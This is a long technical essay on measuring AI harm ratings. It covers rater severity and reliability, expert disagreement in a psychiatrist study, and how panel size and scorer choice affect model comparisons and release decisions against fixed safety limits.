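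To fix the zero point, a team needs information from outside the ratings, such as experts' scores for a set of anchors. The raters judge the anchors without knowing those scores, and the analyst holds the anchors' harmfulness at the experts' values. Suppose the anchors are all about equally harmful, and experts flag 50% of them while the crowd flags 35%. The crowd is then ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.35/0.65) = 0.62 logits more lenient than the experts. For an output that 30% of the crowd flags, adding 0.62 logits gives an expected flag rate of 44% among experts.

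This correction assumes that the experts' severity is right, which is reasonable if they wrote the policy that the ratings are meant to follow. It also assumes that the gap between the experts and the crowd is the same for the anchors as for everything else. If the crowd is lenient about medical advice and strict about insults, anchors that are mostly insults would push the medical scores the wrong way. Sachdeva and Boudol used the same technique to measure the severity of AI raters, but their anchor values came from crowd ratings. Their results therefore show how far each AI model is from the crowd but don't show whether the crowd is too lenient.

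Real outcomes could replace expert judgment. A developer might follow up on released replies and estimate how often those with a given score led to injury, fraud or delayed treatment. This works only if the damage is observable, investigators can trace it to the reply, and future users resemble past ones. Rare damage also takes a lot of data to measure. If one reply in 100,000 contributed to a serious injury, a million replies would include only about ten cases. And if the developer blocks every reply with a high score, it can't observe what those replies would have led to.

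Even experts forecast poorly in mental health. One of the psychiatrists said the profession predicts suicide risk with 54% accuracy. Outcome data would improve on such forecasts, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as damage and how much damage is acceptable.

### Is severity an error?

The argument for treating severity as error has four premises:

1. For a given question, each output has one correct answer.
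2. The correct answer does not depend on who is rating.
3. If two raters consistently give different answers about the same outputs, at least one of them is wrong.
4. Across the whole group of raters, errors of severity cancel out.

Moving everyone to the average severity therefore brings the scores closer to the correct answers. The third premise follows from the first two, but the fourth is a separate assumption, and the zero-point problem shows how it can fail. If only one rater in ten has read the policy carefully, and that rater is the most severe, adjusting to the average makes that rater's scores less accurate.

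The main objection is to the first two premises. Two people can agree on every fact about an output and still disagree about whether to flag it. Let p be the chance that a reply does damage, m the cost of passing a damaging reply and f the cost of flagging a harmless one. It is worth flagging the reply when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, which means when:

p > f / (f + m)

Someone who thinks a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag any reply with more than a 10% chance of doing damage. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should flag only replies with more than a 50% chance. On a logit scale, these thresholds are ln 9 = 2.2 logits apart, which is almost as large as the gap between the most severe and most lenient of the five DICES raters that Niu and colleagues analyzed. Both people can judge the chance of damage correctly and still disagree about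 which replies to flag, because they weigh the two mistakes differently. A question such as "Is this harmful?" leaves that weighing to the rater.

A defender of the error view can reply that the threshold is not up to the rater. If a developer's policy sets the threshold, each output has a correct answer, and a rater who uses a personal threshold is doing the job wrong. This reply works when the ratings are meant to measure conformity to a policy, but not when the developer wants to know what the public thinks, because the public's thresholds are then part of what the ratings should measure.

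The objection has limits too. Some DICES raters seemed severe because they had judged the user's provocations instead of the chatbot's reply, which is a mistake under any of the four definitions. Raters who defend their severity as a standard should at least be able to state a rule that explains their ratings. That rule may still conflict with the policy they were supposed to apply.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

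Jafari and colleagues' study is a good test because it combines ratings with interviews. The team wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention difficulties to suicidal thoughts, and collected 90 responses each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session to agree on the scales, three psychiatrists rated all 360 responses on eight criteria without knowing which model had written them. Single-rater reliability, measured by absolute agreement, ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.30 for active listening.

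The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on the two harm criteria is good or bad. In its results section, it interprets higher scores as more harm and reports that Rater C saw the most danger. But in the appendix rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and the methods section also describes 5 as the best score. The rubric is almost certainly right, because all three psychiatrists averaged about 4 or more on these criteria. If higher scores meant more harm, they would have considered the typical response close to lethal. Rater C, the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy, was therefore the most lenient on harm.

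| Average score (5 is best) | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| All eight criteria | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

This correction undermines the paper's claim that Rater C consistently found the responses more dangerous and less adequate. It also shows why one severity value per psychiatrist would fit badly. Across all eight criteria, such values account for only about a third of the variance between the psychiatrists' averages. Adjusting for C's overall strictness would raise C's harm scores, which were already the highest.

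#### How much is a constant shift?

Giving each psychiatrist a separate severity for each criterion works much better. If each psychiatrist had given every response their own average score for that criterion, the three scores would have differed from their mean by 0.32 points on average, compared with about 0.52 in the real data. These constant shifts could therefore produce roughly three fifths of the disagreement, though this measure can't be divided exactly into parts.

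The shift between raters is largest on boundaries, where the variance between the three raters' averages is 0.82. The average variance of each rater's own scores is at least 0.31, judging from the published counts and averages, and would be about 0.56 if Rater B's scores had a standard deviation of 1. The shift therefore accounts for roughly 60–70% of the total variance. Removing it would raise a single rater's reliability from 0.09 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor.

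The shift accounts for at most half of the variance in scores for severity of harm, because whole-number scores with these averages must vary by a certain minimum. Removing the shift could raise reliability from 0.19 to at most 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the paper interprets as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater scores every output higher than another by the same amount. If one rater gives half the outputs a 1 and half a 2, and another scores each output two points higher, they rank the outputs identically, but alpha with squared differences is 1 − 4/2.5 = −0.6.

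#### How much is a restricted range?

Rater C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 responses, or 92%. When Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. Rater A gave the other 190 responses mostly 3s and 5s, and Rater C still gave 169 of them a 2. The gap between them was therefore usually one point when A gave a 3, two points when A gave a 4 and three points when A gave a 5. Adding a constant to C's scores would correct the average, but those 332 responses would still have identical scores.

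C's other 28 ratings average about 3.6, clearly higher than 2, which suggests that the repeated 2s were not simply careless. In the interview, C described giving a high grade only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised at how few did. C seems to have used the five-point scale to record whether that reminder was present.

The published figures do not show how much of the remaining variance comes from this restricted range and how much from real disagreement about which responses were better. The full ratings are public, so an analyst could estimate the two shares by fitting separate thresholds for each rater.

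#### What no shift removes

Adding a constant to all of a rater's scores doesn't change the correlations between them. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, so B treated the two almost as one quality. The correlation was 0.40 for Rater A and 0.05 for Rater C, though C's narrow range of scores would have lowered it anyway.

Disagreement also varied by topic, from 0.461 points for responses about attention difficulties to 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.602 for hallucinations. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm. A shift of a fixed number of points cannot explain the difference between topics, because it would add the same disagreement to each. But a shift in logits has less effect near the top of the scale, so some of the difference may arise because certain topics drew higher scores.

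The extra disagreement about suicide is also modest compared with the disagreement found on every topic. The gap of 0.137 points between suicide and attention difficulties has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26 and a p-value of about 0.02, which is not adjusted for choosing two topics near the extremes of a list of ten.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5 when rating boundaries, by 0.92 points compared with 0.65 for Llama 3.2. The same panel can therefore rate one AI model more reliably than another.

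#### A difference in values or a gap in the form?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the dispute over boundaries is a conflict of values that further calibration would not resolve. Rater A accepted a response if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater C argued that an AI system has too little information about a user's circumstances to leave out an explicit disclaimer. Both raters gave reasons, and C's ratings fit C's stated rule.

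But the wording of the rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. A score of 4 requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A score of 2 means the response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response that recommends a doctor and does not overstep, but never says it comes from an AI, fits neither description. C gave more weight to the missing statement, while A gave more weight to the referral.

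It would help to ask the psychiatrists separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. They would almost certainly agree on the first question. They might still disagree about whether a response should have to say so, which is a real difference in values, but a developer could settle that in its policy.

Whether C's severity on boundaries was an error therefore depends on what the ratings are supposed to measure. If they are supposed to follow the written rubric, C may have been closer to correct than A. If they are supposed to measure damage to users, the study has no outcome data to check them against. If they are supposed to reflect the average judgment of psychiatrists, three people are too few to estimate it. Only one rater held each of the three clinical outlooks in the paper, so the study also cannot separate the effect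 of an outlook from that rater's habits.

### Careless raters and dissenting ones

Rasch analysts often remove raters who do not fit the model, but poor fit can result from carelessness or a minority view. Suppose a rater judges 100 outputs and flags ten that each had only a 5% chance of a flag under the model. Each of those flags has a squared standardized residual of 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the squared residuals for the other 90 outputs average 1, the rater's outfit, which is the mean over all 100, is (190 + 90)/100 = 2.8, above the usual limit of 1.5. Outfit would be the same whether the rater clicked at random on those ten or recognized a coded insult that everyone else missed.

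Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested a similar problem on DICES-350, treating the 19 raters the DICES team had rejected as examples of bad work. They ranked all 123 raters by each of three common measures of quality and removed the lowest-ranked. Keeping everyone would have been the right decision for 104 of the 123 raters (85%). Two of the measures were more accurate than that, but only when they removed a small share of raters, and they worked best at 2–4%, or about two to five people. Removing more mostly took out raters who disagreed with the majority, and it moved the average ratings further from those of the accepted raters.

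Most of the rejected raters answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, partly because the DICES team counted giving every conversation the same label as one reason to reject a rater. Filters based on agreement work best against random answers. Someone who always answers "No" can agree well with the majority when "No" is the most common answer.

*NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate correct labels for different groups of raters. In simulations, it found that ordinary rating models could make careful raters look unreliable when groups disagreed systematically. Separating the groups requires enough minority raters on each item, and the method became less accurate for the minority as careless answers increased.

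Raters' explanations can help distinguish a mistake from a different standard. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,372 written comments from a pool of 637 people who judged the safety of AI-generated images. Some comments suggest that the rater did a different task from the one intended. The instructions gave priority to the image, but some people also judged the prompt. One wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt "definitely" was not. Others treated technical flaws as harm. For example, one person took a distorted face as a sign of pain.

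In other comments, people applied different standards to the same facts. For a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint, "violent" was the most common reason for calling the image harmful, with 28 mentions. One person wrote that viewers could mistake the paint for blood, while another pointed out that it was described as paint. Both understood the picture but disagreed about whether to judge it by what it was meant to show or by how a stranger might see it.

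The clearest example of the risk in removing outliers is an image whose prompt involved the n-word. Every non-Black rater called the image unsafe, while every Black rater called it safe. A filter based on agreement with the majority would have counted against all the Black raters, although the slur targets Black people. This was a single image, and an atypical one, because Black raters gave higher harm scores on average. Correcting for their average severity would have lowered their scores for this image even further.

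The comments are also incomplete. A third of the raters left none, and Wang and colleagues could not ask follow-up questions, which interviews would have allowed.

It is safer to remove raters on evidence that does not depend on their opinions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking the time spent on each item and using test questions with unambiguous answers. *PhyGround* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, removed raters whose scores hardly varied, and those who gave many identical scores and also either left videos unplayed or finished very quickly. Rater C in the psychiatric study would have passed the test for nearly constant scores, because C's averages ranged from 2.13 to 4.78 across criteria. Missing answers need checking too. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) traces much of one annotator's apparent disagreement to items the annotator left unlabelled.

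### Keeping severity in the results

Researchers can estimate a rater's severity without discarding it. Kennedy and colleagues call it the rater's "perspective" and keep it as an input to their prediction models. A developer can also include it when reporting results from a fitted scale. For an output at −1 logit, the developer could report that a rater of average severity has a 27% chance of flagging it, a rater at +1 a 50% chance and a rater at −1 a 12% chance. Readers who prefer a stricter standard can then use the 50% figure.

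This approach answers part of the objection to adjustment, because the strict rater's standard remains visible. It works less well when raters differ in more than overall severity. The psychiatrists' results would be clearer if reported separately for each standard. Rater A gave about 64% of the responses a 4 or 5 for boundaries, while at most 8% satisfied Rater C. An average hides this difference. For example, a response with a 4 from A and a 2 from C averages 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive reply, although neither psychiatrist thought the response fit that description.

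Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before rating and then labelling their scores with it. Someone still has to choose which standard a response must meet to be acceptable. Choosing it before the results are in prevents a developer from picking whichever standard its model meets.

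## How reliable ratings must be to support a deployment decision

A developer deciding whether to release a new model usually needs to know either whether it is safer than the current model or whether its rate of harm is below a fixed limit. The same ratings can be good evidence for the comparison but poor evidence for whether the model meets the limit, because the panel's average severity cancels out when the two models are compared but still affects the estimated rate of harm.

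Both questions concern a model's average over many outputs, not the scores for single outputs that a panel's dependability describes.

### The error in a model's average

Suppose n_r raters all score the same n_o outputs from one model. In the grand average, the output effects average over n_o values, the rater effects over n_r values, and the residuals over n_r × n_o values, so:

error variance = V(rater)/n_r + V(output)/n_o + V(residual)/(n_r × n_o)

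With the illustrative variance components of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55, having five raters rate the same 1,000 outputs gives a variance of 0.03 + 0.0003 + 0.00011 = 0.0304 for the mean rating, or a standard error of 0.17. An analyst who treats the 5,000 ratings as independent divides the total variance of 1.00 by 5,000 and gets a standard error of 0.014, which is about twelve times too small.

| Design | Ratings | Standard error |
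|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 1,000 outputs | 5,000 | 0.174 |
| 5 raters, 10,000 outputs | 50,000 | 0.173 |
| 20 raters, 250 outputs | 5,000 | 0.094 |
| 50 raters, 100 outputs | 5,000 | 0.078 |
| 50 raters, each with 100 different outputs | 5,000 | 0.056 |

Rating ten times as many outputs barely changes the error, but spreading the original 5,000 ratings over 50 people cuts it by more than half. The design in the last row is not crossed, but estimating a model's average doesn't require a crossed design.

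The figure of 0.174 is also correct only if the analyst knows V(rater). In practice the analyst must estimate it from the same five people, which widens the 95% interval from ±0.34 to ±0.48, a margin of about half the standard deviation of a single rating.

Whether the output term belongs in the formula depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Only generalized accuracy includes error from the choice of questions. NIST's web summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized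 accuracy. A release decision needs generalized accuracy because users will type prompts that are not in the test set.

The same choice arises for raters, and in this example it matters far more. Treating the five raters as fixed lowers the standard error from 0.174 to 0.020, but the result then applies only to those five people.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues favour generalized linear mixed models, here regressions with a random effect for each question. They demonstrate the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks with known answers. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one on reading tables and one on logical fallacies. On the table task, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the fallacy task, the questions were more alike in difficulty and the answers less consistent.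 Rerunning the same questions would therefore reduce the error more on the fallacy task, just as repeat ratings help only when a rater is inconsistent. Their examples involve no human raters, but adding a rater effect would make such a regression a close relative of the many-facet Rasch model, with the advantage that its standard errors would allow for the choice of raters.

### Comparing two models

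When the same people rate both models, their general severity cancels. What remains is the *rater-by-model interaction*, the extent to which a rater is harsher on one model than on the other. With n_o outputs from each model, the error variance of the difference is:

2 × [V(rater × model)/n_r + V(output)/n_o + V(residual)/(n_r × n_o)]

In a study of a single model, V(rater) includes the rater-by-model interaction as well as general severity. Suppose that 0.02 of the 0.15 is interaction and the other 0.13 is general severity. The table gives the standard error of the difference between models for 1,000 outputs per model.

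| Raters | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| A separate panel of five for each model | 0.247 |
| The same five raters for both models | 0.094 |
| The same five raters, if there were no interaction | 0.029 |

Using the same panel removes most of the error, and the interaction accounts for nearly all of what is left.

Using the same prompts for both models helps in a similar way, because a provocative prompt tends to make both look worse. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends pairwise comparisons with confidence intervals on the differences for this reason. In an example from automated scoring, Gringras (*Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2026) gave AI models the same safety questions directly and through "scaffolds", programs that organize a model's work into steps. One scaffold lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. If we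 treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero. An interval that accounts for the shared questions runs from −1.2 to −0.2 and so excludes zero.

When the same raters judge two models, their severity cancels completely only on a scale where it adds a constant. In the Rasch model, that scale is logits, not percentage points. Suppose model A's outputs are at −2 logits and model B's at −3. A rater with a severity of zero flags 12% of A's outputs and 5% of B's, a drop of 60%. A rater with a severity of +2 flags 50% and 27%, a drop of 46%. Both raters find B safer, but they disagree on the size of the gap, both in percentage points and as a proportion. A claim such as "B halves the rate of harmful replies" therefore depends on who is on the panel, even when the ranking of the models does not.

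### Judging a model against a limit

A fixed limit offers no second model to cancel the panel's severity. In 1977, the testing researchers Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a version of the dependability coefficient for decisions of this kind, in which a score either passes a cut or fails it. Applied to single outputs, it is:

dependability at the cut = [V(output) + (mean − cut)²] / [V(output) + (mean − cut)² + error]

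Here "mean" is the average score of all outputs, and "error" is the error variance in the level of one output's score, which is 0.14 for five raters in the illustrative example. If the cut is at the mean, the index is 0.30/0.44 = 0.68, the ordinary dependability coefficient. The index rises to 0.80 if the cut is 0.5 from the mean and to 0.90 if the cut is 1 away.

The index rises because fewer outputs lie close to the cut, where decisions are hardest. The panel is no better at judging those outputs, and one exactly at the cut will still pass about half the time.

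To use the index for release decisions, a developer would have to apply it to models instead of outputs and estimate how much models in general differ in harm. A developer deciding about one model has no set of models from which to estimate this. *Decision consistency*, the chance that two independently chosen panels would reach the same verdict, can be calculated for a single model. If each panel has a probability p of passing the model, the consistency is p² + (1 − p)². The table assumes 1,000 outputs and the same variance components as before.

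| True distance of the model below the limit | Chance of a pass, 5 raters | Consistency, 5 raters | Consistency, 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 59% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 92% | Over 99% |

With five raters, a model whose true score is 0.1 below the limit fails more than a quarter of the time, and two panels disagree about it in 41% of cases. Adding raters does not make verdicts consistent for a model exactly at the limit. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because two panels from the same overly lenient pool will usually agree.

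### The cost of each mistake

A panel can err by passing a model over the limit or by failing one under it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the stakes of both errors in biology, where the model can help a researcher develop a new medical treatment but could also give someone building a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

The rule for flagging a single reply also applies to releasing a model. If R is the loss from a wrong release and H is the loss from a wrong hold, a developer should release the model only if the chance that it is over the limit is below H / (H + R). When R is nine times H, this threshold is 10%.

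Suppose the limit is a flag rate of 25%, the panel's rate is 20%, and individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With five raters, differences in severity alone give the panel's rate a standard error of 15/√5 = 6.7 points. Without other information about the model, there is about a 25% chance that the wider population of raters would flag more than 25% of its outputs. With 50 raters, the standard error is 2.1 points and the chance is about 1%. A developer who releases a model only if this chance is below 10% should therefore hold the model with five raters but release it with 50, even though the panel's flag rate is the same.

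Adding raters therefore benefits a developer with a safe model, because it reduces the error and so reduces how far below the limit the model must be to be released. The rule also depends heavily on R and H, which no rating study can provide. A developer could at least state their ratio before seeing the results.

### Where 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come from

Many researchers skip this calculation and compare a reliability coefficient with a conventional standard, usually 0.70, 0.80 or 0.90. Citations for these standards often lead back to the 1978 edition of *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. He accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research and thought basic research often gained little from reliability far above 0.80. For important decisions based on a person's test score, he set a minimum of 0.90 and preferred 0.95. He chose these figures using his judgment as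 an experienced researcher rather than a calculation. In the 1967 edition, he had accepted 0.50 or 0.60 for early research.

Other fields have their own reliability thresholds. Klaus Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Kishore lists 0.70 as a common benchmark for agreement between automated and human scores, following a 2012 framework for essay scoring.

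Borrowing such standards makes sense because they tie the required reliability to the stakes, and a release affects far more people than one exam result does. Choosing a standard in advance also stops a developer from deciding that 0.55 is good enough after seeing 0.55. But harm ratings can fall well short of these standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a single psychiatrist's ratings of AI responses had a reliability of 0.27. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.53. Reaching 0.70 would take seven psychiatrists per response, 0.80 would take 11, and 0.90 would take 25. According to the study, small groups of specialists already inform deployment decisions in mental health.

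The main argument against borrowing reliability standards such as 0.90 is that the reliability of models' average scores, like that of single outputs' scores, depends on how much the models differ. With 50 raters and 1,000 outputs per model, reliability is 0.90 if the models' true harm has a standard deviation of 0.17, but only 0.43 if all the models are good and the standard deviation is 0.05. A developer could therefore reach 0.90 by adding a few very harmful models to the study.

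Even with a reliability of 0.90, many decisions about models near a limit can be wrong. The standard error of a score is then √(1 − 0.90) = 0.32 times the standard deviation of the scores. A model whose true score is one standard error below the limit has a 16% chance of scoring above it.

The standards make more sense for ratings of single outputs, where a team makes thousands of similar decisions and the reliability coefficient describes how well the ratings separate the outputs on average. When a team is deciding whether to release one model, the standard error and the model's distance from the limit are more informative than any coefficient.

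### Two studies of automated safety scores

Gringras calculated the kind of coefficient that such standards apply to, with AI models as the things measured. The facets were four ways of running each model and four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI judges and simple programs did all the scoring, so the study does not measure how severe human raters are.

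The main study covered six models and 60,112 scored answers, but this analysis used only five models because one had no usable sycophancy results. The generalizability coefficient for a model's overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. Gringras projected that using 12 benchmarks and eight ways of running the models would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

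He reasonably concludes that the interval is too wide to justify basing a release decision on a single combined score, and that the data do not prove the reliability is zero. But most of the width comes from having only five models. The interval is also rough, because he calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random with replacement, and such a draw contains only 3.4 different models on average. Small changes to the analysis also move the estimate a great deal. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model.

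The coefficient of 0.251 applies to ranking models. If a developer wanted to compare a model with a fixed limit, and would accept any similar set of benchmarks, differences in benchmark difficulty would also count as error. In the full data, benchmarks explained 15.1% of the variance in individual results and models only 1.5%, so the dependability coefficient, which includes this error, would be lower than 0.251.

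Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied automated scorers, the counterpart of human raters. Each scorer is an AI judge together with its instructions, scale and threshold. They took five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer, and applied every scorer to the responses of 13 open-source models to every set of prompts. Because every scorer scored the same responses, differences between scorers could not come from the models' behaviour.

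The scorers differed enormously in severity. For responses to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the rates of unsafe verdicts were:

| Scorer | Share of responses called unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | About 45% |
| HarmEval | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | About 12% |

Under a 25% limit, these responses would pass with one scorer and fail with the other four. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons between models.

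A model's unsafe rate typically varied more across scorers on the same prompts (median standard deviation 0.155) than across prompts with the same scorer (0.099). This held for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05, one-sided), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. They also cannot tell whether the judge, the instructions or the threshold caused the difference.

Adjusting for severity would not have solved the problem, because the order of the models also changed, and a uniformly severe scorer would not change the order. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks in all conditions. Those in the middle moved more, and one model trained for finance moved across nine positions. A developer choosing between two similar models is usually comparing neighbours in the ranking, whose order depends most on the choice of scorer and prompts.

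Agreement between benchmarks also varied by type of harm. The average correlation between their model rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, so two benchmarks can both use the label "privacy" and measure rather different things.

### Rare severe outputs

Average scores give very little information about the worst outputs. Suppose raters score 10,000 of a model's answers from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and one answer's score drops from 3 to 0 because it contains working instructions for a weapon. The model's average falls by 0.0003. V(output) rises by about 0.0009, so any reliability coefficient would be almost the same whether the raters caught that answer or missed it.

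The number of outputs rated matters when harms are rare. If raters find no severe outputs among n, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Finding none in 1,000 outputs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 severe outputs per million. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, raters must find no severe outputs among about 30,000, or about 43,000 if they miss 30% of severe ones.

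False alarms cause the opposite problem by inflating estimates of rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reviewer who catches 90 of those 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages produces about 10,000 false alarms and reports a rate of about 1%. A more lenient reviewer who catches the same 90 but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others reports about 0.5%. Both rates are at least 50 times too high, and they differ only because one reviewer is more severe. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can substantially change its estimates.

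Having several people with relevant expertise review every flagged message again would remove most of the false alarms. The team also needs to check a random sample of unflagged messages, since the second review won't catch what the first reviewer missed. Adding more first-stage reviewers helps only if their mistakes differ. If three reviewers each miss 30% of severe messages independently, only about 3% will get past all three, but extra reviewers won't help catch a coded threat that none of them can recognize.

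OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it has selected as likely to go wrong, and cautions that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. Such a test produces many failures, so it is useful for comparing the safety of different models. To judge whether harm in real use stays below a limit, a developer would also need to know how often such conversations occur.

Severe failures need to be counted separately because an average can hide them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI used an AI grader to rate how harmful each unsafe response was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 43% of the unsafe responses from o3, an older model, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15% for GPT-5. These are shares of the unsafe responses, so multiplying each by that model's unsafe rate gives how often serious failures occurred.

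### How developers use human ratings

The same OpenAI paper contains one of the more detailed public accounts of a human safety evaluation. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers scored a response from each of two models on the 0–3 safety scale. The company compared o3 with GPT-5 and, separately, compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training.

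| Model | Average safety | Published standard error | Rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.461 | 0.011 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 2.589 | 0.010 | 90% |
| Smaller model, trained to refuse | 2.513 | 0.009 | 87% |
| Smaller model, trained to give safe partial answers | 2.573 | 0.008 | 90% |

Both differences in average safety had p-values below 0.001. The standard errors are about as large as they would be if the 6,000 to 10,000 ratings of each model were independent. OpenAI does not report how many reviewers there were in total, how much they agreed or how severely they rated.

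This is a serious gap for the levels. If reviewers' severities had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, using a sample of 100 reviewers would add 0.03 to the standard error of each average, about three times the published standard error. A safe rate of 90% might have been several points higher or lower with other reviewers. OpenAI withheld its policy from the reviewers so that the results would reflect how the public sees safety, but it recruited people with a strong record on knowledge work, who may not judge as the public does.

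The comparisons between models are more reliable, because each reviewer scored both responses to a prompt, so a reviewer's general severity cancels out. OpenAI used Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of ratings as independent and so doesn't take advantage of this pairing. It also doesn't account for the possibility that some reviewers prefer one model's style. If the gap between two models varied across reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, 20 reviewers would be enough to establish the difference of 0.128 between o3 and GPT-5, but the difference of 0.060 between the smaller models would require about 50. A mixed model with effects for reviewers and prompts would show whether these differences hold across reviewers, and OpenAI already has the ratings to fit one.

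For its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI used clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o:

| Topic | Responses reviewed | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
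| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they rejected half the responses, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they rejected a fifth. OpenAI reports neither kappa nor a rater model. Reductions of this size are hard to dismiss as noise, provided the same clinicians judged both models, but the exact percentages depend on how strict those clinicians were.

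The clinicians' ratings are separate from the safety scores in the accompanying system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's risks. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, AI graders produced those scores by checking whether each response broke OpenAI's policies. How severe the AI graders were relative to the clinicians matters to anyone who reads the two sets of results together.

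Decisions about the gravest risks tend to rely on fewer people. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic assessed whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The company concluded "with some uncertainty" that it had not. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with the conclusion but objects that it depends too heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also criticize Anthropic for not asking third parties to check this part of the assessment.

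Three experts are too few to establish a level on a subjective scale. Suppose experts' severities differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The average of three experts' ratings then has a standard error of 0.87 from severity alone. Because the standard deviation must also be estimated from those three experts, a typical 95% interval is about ±3.7 points, so an average rating of 3 would be consistent with a true level of 6.

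*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of a larger exercise with Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants used the model to work on two biological and chemical scenarios, with 16 people in each, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants (81%, 95% interval 57% to 93%) said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. This figure reflects what participants believed, not a test of how they would have done without the model.

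Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Reading this as a gain in capability assumes that the graders in both rounds applied the same standard. The new graders could test that assumption with little extra work by scoring a few of the old reports.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Without a stated cutoff, nobody can calculate the dependability of the decision or the chance that a second panel would have decided differently.
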